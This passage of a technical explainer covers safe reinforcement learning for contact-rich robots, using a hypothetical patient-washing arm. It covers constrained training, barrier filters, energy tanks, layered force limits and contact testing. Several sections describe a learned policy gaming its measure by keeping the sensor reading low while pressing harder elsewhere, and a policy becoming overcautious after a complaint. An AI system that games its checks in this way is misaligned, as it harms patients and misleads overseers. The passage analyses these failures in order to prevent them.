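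Zhang and colleagues mention risk-aware limits as a way to reduce rare but damaging force spikes. One version limits the average cost of only the worst outcomes. Among the worst 1 in 1,000 fast strokes, half cause injuries, so their average cost is 50 points, compared with 0.05 across all fast strokes. A robot that occasionally causes injuries would therefore have much more difficulty meeting the limit, although training still needs enough examples of injuries to estimate the average.

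The reward can make matters worse if it keeps rising until the moment of harm. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave until it cuts the customer. Scrubbing may work the same way, with each extra newton of force removing a little more dirt until the skin breaks.

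### Constrained training of general-purpose robots

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied an average-cost constraint to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained a simulated wheeled robot with an arm to find an object, pick one up, or do both in computer-generated homes.

Each unsafe event added one point to the cost. The events were colliding or getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that had gone out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, making a precariously placed object fall, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The team set the cost limit at 20 percent of the cost of FLaRe, a comparison method that trains only for task success. A self-adjusting multiplier like the one described earlier enforced the limit during training.

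The table gives the average cost per run, with the success rate in brackets.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 (82%) | 4.8 (75%) | 1.9 (87%) |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 (91%) | 7.5 (92%) | 0.4 (93%) |
| Find and pick up | 43.4 (61%) | 18.2 (45%) | 8.1 (64%) |

The total cost over the three tasks fell from 62.8 with FLaRe to 10.3 with SafeVLA, a reduction of 83.6 percent. SafeVLA's cost also stayed low on tasks it couldn't complete, averaging 2.2 compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

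This cost does not measure human injury, because none of the events it counts involves a person. It also gives bumping a wall in a corner the same weight as touching a hot stove, so the total can fall while the most serious events become more frequent. In the team's breakdown by type of event, the total fell from 12.0 with FLaRe to 1.8 with SafeVLA, but contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. That is still below the 0.218 for the model both methods started from, and with so few events the increase may be due to chance.

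A large reduction in unsafe events also doesn't guarantee safety. SafeVLA still averaged about eight unsafe events per run on the hardest task. Its limit was a fraction of what a careless robot did, which doesn't establish how much harm would be acceptable. If the same percentage reduction applied to the washing arm, its injuries would fall from five to about 0.8 per 10,000 strokes. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and includes no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. Kim and colleagues likewise find only limited evidence for safety built into policies, and weak formal support for it in long tasks with a lot of contact.

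Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tried to avoid the trade between reward and harm. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe after a proposed movement. If it can, training considers only the task. If it can't, training considers only getting back to safety. The critic approximates the value

$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t}\, \gamma^t \ell(s_t)$

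where $\ell$ is a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. The minimum picks out the worst moment of a run, so a hundred good moments can't make up for a bad one.

This is closer to a worst-case constraint, but the training rule still averages over possible outcomes when chance affects what happens next. In one comparison, Tayal and Nambi gave safe moments a margin of 1 and collisions a margin of −5. With those values, a stroke with a 1 in 2,000 risk of injury would have an average margin of about 0.997, so the critic would class it as safe.

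Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's cost was 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's on average across five simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Their results show a reduction of 55 percent when the costs are summed across tasks, and 47 percent when the reductions for each task are averaged. Depending on the task, ShieldVLA reached the goal without any violation in 32 to 68 percent of runs. They have not yet validated it on physical robots.

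*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a learned video model instead of a conventional simulator. The video model predicts what the camera would show after each movement. A separate network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, and the constraint is meant to keep the average estimate over the 16 riskiest steps at or below 0.2.

In simulation, SafeDojo raised the share of runs completed without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest alternative. It also did best on average in five tasks with a real Franka arm. But it measures harm as the probability of touching an obstacle, and that measure would be of little use to a robot arm that washes patients, because the arm has to touch the patient on every stroke.

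### Rare harm and forgetting

A policy that has learned to avoid a danger stops producing examples of it. If the robot keeps learning from its recent experience, those examples disappear from the training data, and the policy can drift back to the old mistake.

Suppose the washing arm makes 5,000 strokes a day, learns every night from the latest 50,000, and cut two patients in its first week. Ten days after the second cut, the data include neither cut, and nothing in them teaches the arm to avoid the stroke that caused both. A larger penalty for cuts wouldn't help, because the data contain no cuts to penalize.

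Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player on a hill moves left or right in small, slightly random steps, earns more points the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge. A standard deep Q-network, which predicts the total future reward of each action, quickly learned to keep the player away from the edge. As training continued, the network gradually shifted to always moving the player uphill, and the player began to die again.

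Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability $F$ of a catastrophe within a set number of moves. After each catastrophe, the program stores the moves just before it in a permanent danger memory and the earlier moves of that attempt in a safe memory. It trains the fear network on equal numbers from both, however rare catastrophes have become. The main network then learns towards the target

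$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$

where the first two terms predict reward much as in MaxPain, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40 and a single move earned at most one point, so a 10 percent chance of imminent death cost four points.

Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 attempts. Showing the ordinary network its past catastrophes more often did not help, so the warning zone before the catastrophe seems to matter. In a pole-balancing task, a zone of only five moves gave the warning too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended it to 20 moves. An arm that chooses 15 movements a second makes five moves in a third of a second.

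The results on three Atari games were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, it learned to score, while the ordinary agent never did in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it was trading lives for points, which suggests that an agent trained to fear a danger may still accept it for a higher score.

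The method also assumes that the best policy rarely goes near danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$ if the best policy goes near danger with probability at most $\epsilon$ and rewards lie between zero and one. With $\lambda$ at 40 and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4. For an arm that spends a fifth of its time scrubbing close to a wound, the bound is 8, which is uninformative because the average reward cannot exceed 1. The fear network also learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, which is too late when the robot is working on a real patient.

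Later work supports keeping dangerous examples in the data. When the SafeVLA team trained with the same constraint in one-room homes without the five kinds of hazard, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0, compared with 1.9 after full training and slightly worse than with the fixed penalty. SafeDojo trains its safety network on a fixed set of 1,500 recorded runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, so collisions stay in the training data. ShieldVLA's critic learns from stored runs for a similar reason, but Tayal and Nambi still list very rare unsafe events as a limitation.

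A washing arm can forget in this way only if it keeps learning, so an arm whose policy stays frozen after approval will not. The typical sign of forgetting is that the arm again causes a type of injury it had not caused for a long time. Engineers can keep permanent records of dangerous contacts, include them in every update, and reproduce the contacts on a manikin before the updated arm touches a patient.

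### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. It can make a harm prediction wrong because a movement produces a different force than it did in training, or because the same force does different harm.

Suppose the washing arm has learned from adult forearms that pushing the cloth 3 mm deeper adds 15 N of force. Over a bony wrist that is three times as stiff, the same movement adds 45 N. A stiffer sponge or a thick sleeve would also change the force. A working force sensor exposes these errors because its reading no longer matches the prediction.

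The sensor can't detect a change in how the force affects the body. Fifteen newtons can produce the same reading as on a healthy forearm but do much more harm when applied to an older person's thin skin, a child's arm, sunburned skin or a glucose monitor stuck to the upper arm.

Sensors change as well. If a worn sensor reads 20 percent low, a policy that holds the reading at 20 N presses with 25 N. Fitting a new type of sensor may not solve the problem, since Pei finds limited evidence that touch models carry over from one sensor to another. Pei also finds limited evidence that robot hands stay reliable over long periods.

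Experiments on general-purpose robots have mostly changed what the camera sees. In the SafeVLA experiments, changing the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces raised SafeVLA's cost for picking up an object from 0.37 to 1.82, which was still about a quarter of FLaRe's cost in ordinary conditions. In Tayal and Nambi's tests with a small wheeled robot, unfamiliar colours raised SafeVLA's cost from 14.6 to 22.6 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8.

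Tayal and Nambi suggest that their critic becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar and steers the robot towards safety sooner. But they also say that the finished policy runs without the critic, so it is unclear why the policy is robust.

SafeDojo lost its clear lead when obstacles were placed differently than in training. The researchers trained it with obstacles close to the target object, then tested it with obstacles farther away but still in the arm's path. In that test, it only roughly matched the best method that trains without a video model. Moving an obstacle is a milder change than going from a manikin to a frail person.

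The gap between simulation and hardware is another form of distribution shift. SafeVLA ran its policy for picking up objects on a real two-armed robot, after tuning the simulator to match the robot's motion and converting camera images into estimated object positions. It reports that the policy avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but provides only videos as evidence, with no collision counts. For its real arm, SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so its safety network learned about unsafe contact only from simulation. If a real collision develops differently from a simulated one, the network may not predict it.

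Training with more varied bodies, cloths and sensors reduces the problem, but no training set covers every patient. Engineers can also train several harm predictors on different parts of the data and have the arm press less, or call a carer, when the predictors disagree. The SafeVLA team plans to estimate uncertainty for a similar purpose, but Kim and colleagues consider intervention triggered by uncertainty immature. Until such intervention improves, it is safest to treat a new tool, sensor or group of patients as a new installation, starting at a low force and measuring again.

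### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

A robot that avoids a contact after a bad experience gets no evidence that the contact is usually harmless. Suppose two of the washing arm's first ten shoulder strokes hurt because the patient had a bruise there. The arm estimates a risk of 20 percent and stops washing shoulders. The true risk for other patients may be 0.5 percent, but the estimate can't improve without more strokes. Carers would notice unwashed patches, long hesitations and jobs they have to finish by hand.

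Crude labels can also make a robot too cautious. ShieldVLA normally learns from a danger score on a scale from safe to unsafe, which an image model produces by answering weighted questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the score with a yes-or-no label for collisions, the safety cost on a simulated Franka arm fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but the success rate also fell from 45 to 25 percent. They explain that the critic no longer had information about near misses and treated too many movements as dangerous. When the task was to find and pick up an object, however, the yes-or-no version had a higher success rate, 60 percent compared with 49, and a higher safety cost.

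A graded score helps only if it measures the right thing. One of ShieldVLA's standard navigation questions is whether the robot is touching an obstacle. A washing arm would score badly on an equivalent question throughout a good wash, because washing requires contact.

A robot arm that has become too cautious after a complaint can increase its pressure in small steps. It could resume with strokes light enough to be harmless even on a bruise, and press harder only if the patient agrees. It should also store the bruise as a fact about that patient's shoulder, so that it doesn't change how it washes everyone else.

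Unreported harm has the opposite effect. Suppose a firm stroke earns 0.1 points more than a gentle one, but hurts one time in 50 and loses 10 points when it does. Its true expected penalty is 0.2 points, so the policy should avoid it. But if only one painful stroke in ten reaches the training data, the penalty appears to be 0.02 points and the policy adopts the firm stroke. Each later stroke that hurts without a complaint also enters the data as harmless. The robot seems to be improving because it finishes sooner and few people complain.

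Delayed harm is easy to miss in the same way, since a bruise may appear the next day. Even when the harm is recorded, training may attribute it to the wrong movement. SafeVLA's training penalizes only the last step of an accident that unfolds over several steps, a simplification that the team hopes to improve.

The best remedy is to collect the missing reports. The arm can prompt the person being washed for a report at set points during the wash, and a carer can check the skin the next day and match any marks to the stored force record. Strokes with no answer should count as unknown, not harmless. Engineers can also let updates make the robot gentler automatically but require a person to approve any update that lets it press harder. This tends to make the robot too cautious over time, so someone has to check whether the limits are too low as well as too high.

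### Keeping the reading low

A policy that loses points for a high force reading learns to keep the reading low, which isn't always the same as pressing gently. Suppose the washing arm loses points whenever its wrist sensor reads more than 20 N, and the patient's arm keeps sliding on the sheet during scrubbing. During training, the robot happens to rest its elbow on the patient's upper arm. This holds the patient's arm still, and the cloth now cleans well at 15 N. But the elbow presses with 60 N, so the patient bears 75 N while the sensor reads 15 N.

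Random variation produces the movement and the reward makes it more common, so the policy can learn it without understanding the sensor. The example is invented, but it is ordinary for a sensor to miss a load and for a task to become easier when the robot uses that load.

The timing of the measurement can leave similar gaps. If the penalty depends on the average force over one second, the arm can press with 110 N for a tenth of a second and 10 N for the rest, and still average 20 N. If the software resets the sensor to zero while the cloth is already pressing on the skin with 10 N, every later reading is 10 N too low. A policy that can influence when the reset happens could learn to press the cloth against the skin beforehand.

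In use, the signs of this failure would be bruises away from the washed area, odd postures and an excellent force record. SafeVLA used GPT-4, a language model, to look for new kinds of unsafe behaviour in the robot's runs, then measured five of them, none of which had been a separate category in training. The SafeVLA model did much better than FLaRe, scoring 0.24 per run for repetitive spinning and rocking against FLaRe's 5.36, where lower is safer. But the original categories already covered between 95 and 100 percent of the events in the new ones, so the training had penalised most of the same events under other names. The check therefore gives little evidence about harm that the original measure misses.

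A better check uses a measurement that was not used in training. A pressure mat under the patient, or a manikin with sensors throughout its body, would register the extra 60 N from the elbow. Touch-sensitive skin on the robot's arm would reduce the blind spot too, and engineers can prevent the policy from resetting the sensor. If they add the mat's readings to the reward, though, the policy may learn to get around the mat as well, so they need to keep at least one independent measurement out of training.

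## Putting a fixed limit around learned behaviour

A robot running a learned policy can stop avoiding a danger it was trained to avoid, encounter a patient unlike any in its training data, or press where its sensor can't detect the force. Engineers can't rule out these failures through training alone, so they surround the policy with limits that training doesn't change. One such design has four layers. The learned policy chooses the motion, and a safety filter corrects any command that would break a limit. A separate stop, simple enough for its maker to prove how reliable it is, halts the arm or backs it off if the filter fails. The hardware limits the force and energy the arm can deliver, whatever the software does.

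When the washing arm presses into a forearm at 0.05 m/s, the force rises by 0.25 N per millisecond, so it matters how quickly each layer responds. The table's policy and filter rates come from SHaRe-RL, an assembly system described below, and the stop's reaction time is an assumption.

| Layer | What it works from | How fast it acts | Force added in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Camera images, force readings and the task | 10 times a second | 25 N |
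| Filter | Force and position readings, and a model of the contact | 500 times a second | 0.5 N |
| Independent stop | Its own sensors and a few fixed limits | Within 20 ms | 5 N |
| Hardware | No measurements | Always in effect | None |

Only the policy can use a camera image to avoid a plaster on the forearm, but it is far too slow to catch a sudden rise in force. The stop is fast enough but can't tell a forearm from a mattress. A light arm with weak motors and soft padding needs no reaction time.

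### Correcting a command as little as possible

To change a command no more than necessary, many safety filters use a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive while the robot is within its limit and negative once it has exceeded it. For a force limit, $h$ can be the remaining margin:

$h = F_{max} - F$

At each step the filter requires

$h_{k+1} - h_k \ge -\alpha h_k$

where $h_k$ is the margin now, $h_{k+1}$ is the margin after the next step, and $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The robot may therefore use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining margin in one step. It can get closer and closer to the limit without crossing it.

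Suppose the limit is 35 N, the arm is pressing with 25 N, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The margin is 10 N and may shrink to 5 N, so the next force may be at most 30 N. The filter assumes a forearm stiffness of 5 N per millimetre. If the policy's command would push the cloth 0.4 mm deeper, the predicted force is 27 N and the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the command would push it 2 mm deeper, the predicted force is 35 N, so the filter cuts the movement to 1 mm. On the next two steps it would allow at most 32.5 N and then 33.75 N.

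The same inequality also brings the arm back if something has pushed it past the limit. At 40 N the margin is −5 N and must rise to at least −2.5 N, so the filter makes the arm retreat by at least half a millimetre.

A filter can also enforce a minimum force. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) describes a robot hand whose filter keeps the force at each fingertip between the minimum needed to stay in contact and a set maximum. These two requirements could conflict, so the filter can cut the force used to move the object to zero so that a permitted command always exists. On the washing arm, a minimum force would keep the cloth on the skin, but the designers would have to let the maximum take priority if the patient moved.

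### Why the guarantee weakens at contact

In the example, the filter measures the current force correctly but predicts the next one from an assumed stiffness. Over a bony wrist three times as stiff as assumed, the permitted 1 mm of movement adds 15 N instead of 5 N. The arm then presses with 40 N, even though the filter has worked as designed.

If the real stiffness is $r$ times the assumed one, a step that uses the full allowance leaves a margin of

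$h_{k+1} = (1 - \alpha r)\,h_k$

which is negative if $r$ is greater than $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the filter tolerates tissue up to twice as stiff as assumed. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, it tolerates tissue four times as stiff, and the force over the wrist rises only to 32.5 N. A small $\alpha$ costs little time in a fast filter. Starting from 25 N on the softer forearm, the arm could still get within 0.6 N of its limit in ten steps, or 20 milliseconds at 500 steps a second.

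In *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026) studied prediction errors of this kind in four simulated systems: a box resting on a surface, a box pushed along a plane, a box tipped on its edge, and a hopping robot. They set $\alpha$ to 0.95, which leaves almost no room for error. The standard filter greatly reduced the excess force but often didn't eliminate it. With a limit of 1.3 in the simulator's units, the hopper's force peaked at 1.40 without the filter and 1.31 with it.

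They then tightened the limit by a fixed margin, based on how far the filter had underestimated the force in trial runs near the limit. With the margin, none of the four systems exceeded its limit in the runs reported, but the filter had to change the controller's commands more. For the hopper, a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate in the trials made the average correction about 48 percent larger than with no margin.

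A more accurate prediction wasn't always safer. The simulator replaces the abrupt start of contact with a smooth curve, and less smoothing makes the filter's prediction more accurate. For the resting box, the force stayed within the limit at only one of four smoothing levels in the first comparison. It exceeded the limit with both more and less smoothing, because changing the level also changed how the box and the filter behaved together. Lee and colleagues didn't test the method on hardware or against unsmoothed contact, and the margins apply only to the conditions they sampled.

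Contact with skin is also abrupt. Before the cloth touches the forearm, the force is zero and moving the hand doesn't change it. A filter based only on the current force and stiffness would therefore have its full 35 N margin until impact and permit any approach speed. It needs an estimate of the distance to the skin, or a separate speed limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their survey that designers may need several proofs of safety, or ones that take the type of contact into account, because a proof for one type may not carry over to another, but either approach only helps if the robot detects the change in contact in time.

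*ContactRL* limits the kinetic energy of the robot's hand to try to keep contact below 50 N, without modelling the contact force. But the force that a given energy produces still depends on stiffness. In the spring model used earlier, 0.05 joules produces 50 N against a person's chest with a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, and 87 N against a person's hand with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. The spring model leaves out any force the motors add after contact.

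### An energy budget

An energy tank is a number in the control software that represents how much energy the controller may still release. Every push that moves something uses some of it up. In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, the software multiplies each command by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$g \le \min\left(\dfrac{P_{max}}{p},\ \dfrac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\right)$

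where $p$ is the power that the command would use, $P_{max}$ is the power limit, $E$ is the energy left in the tank, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The tank then loses $g\,p\,\Delta t$.

Suppose the controller commands a force of 30 N while the hand moves at 0.2 m/s, which takes 6 watts. A power limit of 3 watts halves the command to 15 N. If the tank holds only 0.02 joules and a step lasts 10 milliseconds, the energy limit is stricter and cuts the command to 10 N. The tank is then empty, so the next command is multiplied by zero.

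The right amount of starting energy is hard to choose. If the cloth meets 6 N of friction along a 30 cm stroke, thirty strokes use 54 joules. With less than that, the arm stops before the patient is clean, but if all 54 joules are available at once, an arm with an effective mass of 12 kg could reach 3 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that a very full tank satisfies the formal condition for passivity, meaning that the robot can't generate unlimited energy, but has no effect on the commands until it runs out. Passivity guarantees stable contact with many unknown environments, but a passive robot can still release a dangerous amount of energy in a short time.

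A power limit helps with that. At 1 watt, the arm could still make those strokes at 0.1 m/s, but it would need at least 54 seconds to release the 54 joules. But neither limit prevents painful pressing. Pressing a forearm with a stiffness of 5 N per millimetre up to 35 N takes only about 0.12 joules, and holding that force takes none because nothing moves. The washing arm would therefore need a force limit as well as a tank.

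A real robot arm slid a tool through a maze while an energy tank limited its power. The arm succeeded in 89 percent of runs with a policy that planned smooth paths and in 60 percent with a policy that chose its velocity step by step. The tank interrupted the step-by-step policy so often that the arm moved hesitantly. Force stayed at or below 8.5 N for 95 percent of the time with the smooth policy, compared with 11.2 N with the other. Measured power still exceeded the limit 2.3 percent of the time with the smooth policy and 3.1 percent with the step-by-step policy, so the tank reduced excess power but did not eliminate it.

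### A limit that shrinks on contact

A robot needs more force to accelerate its arm through empty space than it should apply to a delicate part. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, therefore made the force limit depend on the measured force:

$F_{lim} = F_{max}\left[a + (1-a)\,e^{-|F|/\theta}\right]$

Here $F_{max}$ is the limit in free space, $a$ is the smallest fraction to which the limit can shrink, and $\theta$ sets how quickly it shrinks. Each direction of movement has its own limit. In the experiments, the limit was 30 N in free space and settled at 5 N in contact.

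The limit settles at a balance point, where the force it permits equals the force that produced it. With some settings, it never settles. Suppose the measured force always equals the limit from the previous step. With $a$ at 0.12 and $\theta$ at 1.70 N, the limit drops to 3.6 N after a contact of 20 N, rises to 6.8 N, drops to 4.1 N and keeps swinging by less and less until it reaches 5 N. With $a$ at zero and $\theta$ at 2.79 N, the balance point is also 5 N, but the limit swings between almost zero and almost 30 N. To rule out such settings, Stranghöner and colleagues give the condition that, near the balance point, a small change in measured force must change the limit by a smaller amount.

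The researchers tested the limit by commanding an arm to push with 20 N against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the force settled to within 1 N of the target after an average of 0.3 seconds. They describe the force bound as provable, but the proof assumes that the measured force equals the last permitted command. It leaves out the arm's momentum, so it doesn't cover the first impact. The limits also apply to each direction separately, so forces of 5 N in all three directions at once combine to 8.7 N.

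The arm learned to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. It trained on the real hardware for three hours, with 20 human demonstrations and a person correcting it when necessary. Scripted movements handled the approach and the final snap, and the policy learned only the alignment. The arm succeeded in all 20 test runs and took 3.5 seconds on average, a second less than a skilled human operating the robot. A comparison method without the scripted structure succeeded in 65 percent of runs.

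Those results depend on much more than the force limit. The demonstrations, in which a human controlled the arm, give a more direct comparison. Every attempt succeeded with the shrinking limits, taking 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 90 percent in 5.2 seconds when the limits were the same in free space and in contact. Shrinking the limit evidently didn't prevent useful work. For scrubbing skin, designers would choose a balance point above 5 N, and the formula allows that.

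### Predicting a violation and handing over

Another approach uses a second learned network, called a safety critic, to estimate the risk of the next movement. If the risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over from the task policy. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) combined this with variable stiffness. Without a camera, the robot pushed a 30 mm peg through a maze with 50 mm channels and had to shove loose obstacles aside. The task imitates laying cables inside a wall.

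The policy set a movement of up to 3 cm along each of two directions and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N per metre. If a wall blocked a 3 cm movement in one direction, the arm would push with 9 N at the lowest stiffness and 30 N at the highest. The policy could vary how hard the arm pushed, but only within a range the engineers had fixed.

The critic learned the value

$Q = c + (1 - c)\,\gamma\,Q'$

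where $c$ is 1 if the robot breaks its force limit and 0 otherwise, $Q'$ is the expected risk at the next step, and $\gamma$ was 0.65. A certain violation therefore counts as 1 if it is immediate, 0.65 if it is one step away and 0.42 if it is two steps away. The recovery policy took over when the estimate exceeded 0.7, so an accurate critic would intervene only at the last moment.

Before the main training, a script moved the simulated arm in random directions to produce collisions. Only 185 of the 40,018 recorded movements broke the limit. The critic received force and torque readings but not the arm's position, so it couldn't memorise where the walls were.

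The team compared SRL-VIC with versions that lacked either the recovery policy or the variable stiffness. An arm with its stiffness fixed at 300 N per metre broke the limit least often but got stuck at the obstacles. SRL-VIC had the next fewest violations and the most successes. The trained policy completed 100 simulated runs without a violation. On a real arm, it first succeeded in four of five trials. After the team retrained it with noisy sensor readings, it succeeded in all six. In one unfamiliar maze, it failed to find the exit but didn't break the limit.

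SRL-VIC checks a movement before it starts, but the risk can change once it is under way. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) moved the critic into the fast control loop, where it can interrupt the movement. In a simulated maze with a force limit of 30 N, Bresa averaged 82 successes and 166 violations over 500 training attempts, while SRL-VIC averaged 11 successes and 271 violations. The best trained version of Bresa succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated runs, with two violations, and in all ten runs on a real arm, with none.

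Two violations in 200 runs may be acceptable for a peg in a maze, but neither those nor the 166 violations during training would be acceptable for a patient. The critic is also a learned model, with all the weaknesses described in the previous section, so it should operate inside the fixed limits and can't replace them.

### How the layers interfere with one another

A policy can come to rely on the limiter. Suppose the washing arm trains with a filter that caps every push at 20 N. A policy that commands 50 N cleans as well as one that commands 20 N and is not penalised, so it does not learn to command less. The arm then runs constantly at its limit, and if the filter fails, it presses with 50 N.

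The remedy is to penalize the policy during training for being corrected. *HULK* (2026) describes a humanoid robot trained with a barrier filter on its leg commands and rewarded for needing less correction. The researchers removed the filter after training, and they note that the finished policy doesn't inherit the filter's guarantee. A robot that touches patients should keep the filter. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) similarly constrains how far and how fast the policy may drain its energy tank during training, so that it learns to use energy sparingly.

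When a filter changes a command, engineers also have to decide whether to record the original command or the changed one. Bresa learns from the movement the arm actually made, which worked better in preliminary tests. But a log of only those movements doesn't show what the policy originally commanded. The washing arm should store both commands, because a growing gap between them is an early sign that the policy has come to depend on the filter.

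Filters can also block useful movements. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter that kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also kept it from lifting the bag. One cause is training on yes-or-no labels, which leave the filter unable to compare the risks of different movements until the last moment. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filtered robot may also repeat the same loop forever or come to rest in the wrong place. In simulated obstacle avoidance, they removed some of these resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together.

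If a person is caught, the filter may block the movement that would release them. For example, if a patient's sleeve has hooked onto the gripper, the arm may have to move a few millimetres towards the skin to free it, and the filter may not allow this. An empty energy tank can also prevent release, because the formula then reduces to zero even a command to pull back. With a force command, the arm goes slack, but with a velocity command it holds its position and may keep squeezing. Designers therefore need to plan a release movement with its own small allowance of force and energy.

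The outermost limit can be too loose to prevent pain. Suppose a team raises the independent stop from 25 N to 250 N because of false alarms. That is still below 291 N, the lowest force at which a finger broke in the car-window tests, but it is more than three times the median pain threshold on the forearm. The stop would protect against fractures but leave the policy and the filter as the only protection against pain.

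The stop also has to use its own sensor, because a stuck wrist sensor would otherwise disable both it and the filter.

A limit isn't fixed if the learned layer can raise it. If an arm raised its limit by 5 percent after every wash without a complaint, the limit would go from 35 N to 57 N in ten such washes. A person should have to approve any increase, as with policy updates that let the arm press harder.

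### Washing a forearm

Suppose the engineers want the force on a forearm to stay below 35 N. The robot's arm has an effective mass of 12 kg and approaches the skin at 0.05 m/s. The tissue has a stiffness of 5 N per millimetre, and the bed keeps the forearm from recoiling. The engineers let the policy press with up to 15 N, set the filter at 20 N and set the independent stop at 25 N.

If the stop took 40 milliseconds to cut the drive, the force would reach 35 N by then. The arm would still be moving, and its momentum would take the force to

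$\sqrt{F^2 + m k v^2} = \sqrt{35^2 + 12 \times 5{,}000 \times 0.05^2} \approx 37\ \text{N}$

To keep the force below 35 N, the stop has to act within about 31 milliseconds. Over a wrist three times as stiff, it would have less than 4 milliseconds, but reducing the approach speed to a third would give it 37 milliseconds. The engineers should use the slower speed for the whole forearm, so that safety doesn't depend on the policy recognising a wrist. Only movement towards the skin has to be this slow, so the cloth can slide along the arm faster.

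| Value | Fixed or learned | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Path and pressure of each stroke, up to 15 N | Learned | Engineers, by retraining and testing the policy |
| Comfort limit for this patient, at most 15 N | Fixed at the start of the wash | The patient or the robot may lower it; a carer may raise it again with the patient's agreement |
| Filter limit of 20 N and its stiffness margin | Fixed | Engineers, after new force measurements |
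| Stop at 25 N and the approach speed | Fixed | The person responsible for the safety assessment |
| Moving mass, motor strength and padding | Fixed | The manufacturer, by changing parts |

The numbers are illustrative, but the order of the limits matters. Each limit must be far enough above the one inside it that ordinary variation doesn't trigger it, and far enough below 35 N to leave time to react. When the stop triggers, it should let the arm yield or back away, because a frozen arm could keep the patient's forearm pinned to the bed.

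None of these force limits covers the metal clip, so the engineers still have to round and pad it.

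## Testing and certifying the result

The washing arm's limits depend on assumed values for tissue stiffness and reaction time, so before the arm touches a patient, someone has to measure how hard it actually presses. This is fairly simple for a fixed limit but much harder for learned behaviour. The standards and laws for robots that rely on learned behaviour are still incomplete.

### Measuring a contact

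To test a robot that works under power and force limiting, testers let it hit or squeeze a measuring device instead of a person. A spring in the device gives way as a body part would, and a rubber pad on top imitates soft tissue. A sensor records the force throughout the contact, and a pressure-sensitive film on the pad records how the force is spread. Testers choose a spring and pad to match the body region. For the forearm, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 40 N per millimetre.

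The robot runs its real program with its real tool and load. The tester places the measuring device where a person could plausibly be hit and where the contact would be worst, such as the fastest part of the path, a posture with a large effective mass, or a spot where the gripper moves toward a table. The highest force in the first half second of contact must stay within the limit for impacts, and any force after that must stay within the limit for clamping.

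A measuring device bolted to a table can't recoil, so it overstates the force on a limb that is free to move. For a 12 kg robot hitting a free forearm, the reading is about 2.6 times too high. Testers can mount the device on a slide or correct the reading by calculation. The bolted device represents a patient's forearm lying on a bed better than it does a free one.

A test result applies only to the tool, load and program that the tester used. Suppose the industrial arm from the earlier worked example strikes a fixed chest device with 260 N, which is within the 280 N limit for an impact. If its load then increases from 2 kg to 5 kg, its effective mass rises from 12 kg to 15 kg. At the same speed, the force rises by 12 percent to 291 N, which exceeds the limit. A new gripper with a sharper corner could exceed the pressure limit even if the force stayed the same. This is why DGUV wants new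 measurements after such changes.

The washing arm might fail its first test too. Its designers assumed that the forearm has a stiffness of 5 N per millimetre, but the standard forearm spring is eight times as stiff. At an approach speed of 0.05 m/s, the arm's momentum would take the force to

$\sqrt{25^2 + 12 \times 40{,}000 \times 0.05^2} \approx 43\ \text{N}$

even if the independent stop cut the drive the instant the force reached 25 N. With a stop that takes 20 milliseconds, the arm would have to approach at about 0.01 m/s to stay below 35 N. The washcloth would soften the contact somewhat, which this calculation leaves out. The engineers could argue that a relaxed forearm under a cloth is softer than the standard spring, but they would need measurements to support that. They should also repeat the test with the cloth pulled aside, so that the film records the pressure under the metal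 clip.

### Why a few tests can't clear a learned policy

Contact measurements work well for a scripted robot because it follows the same path at the same speed every time, and the tester can usually work out where contact would be worst.

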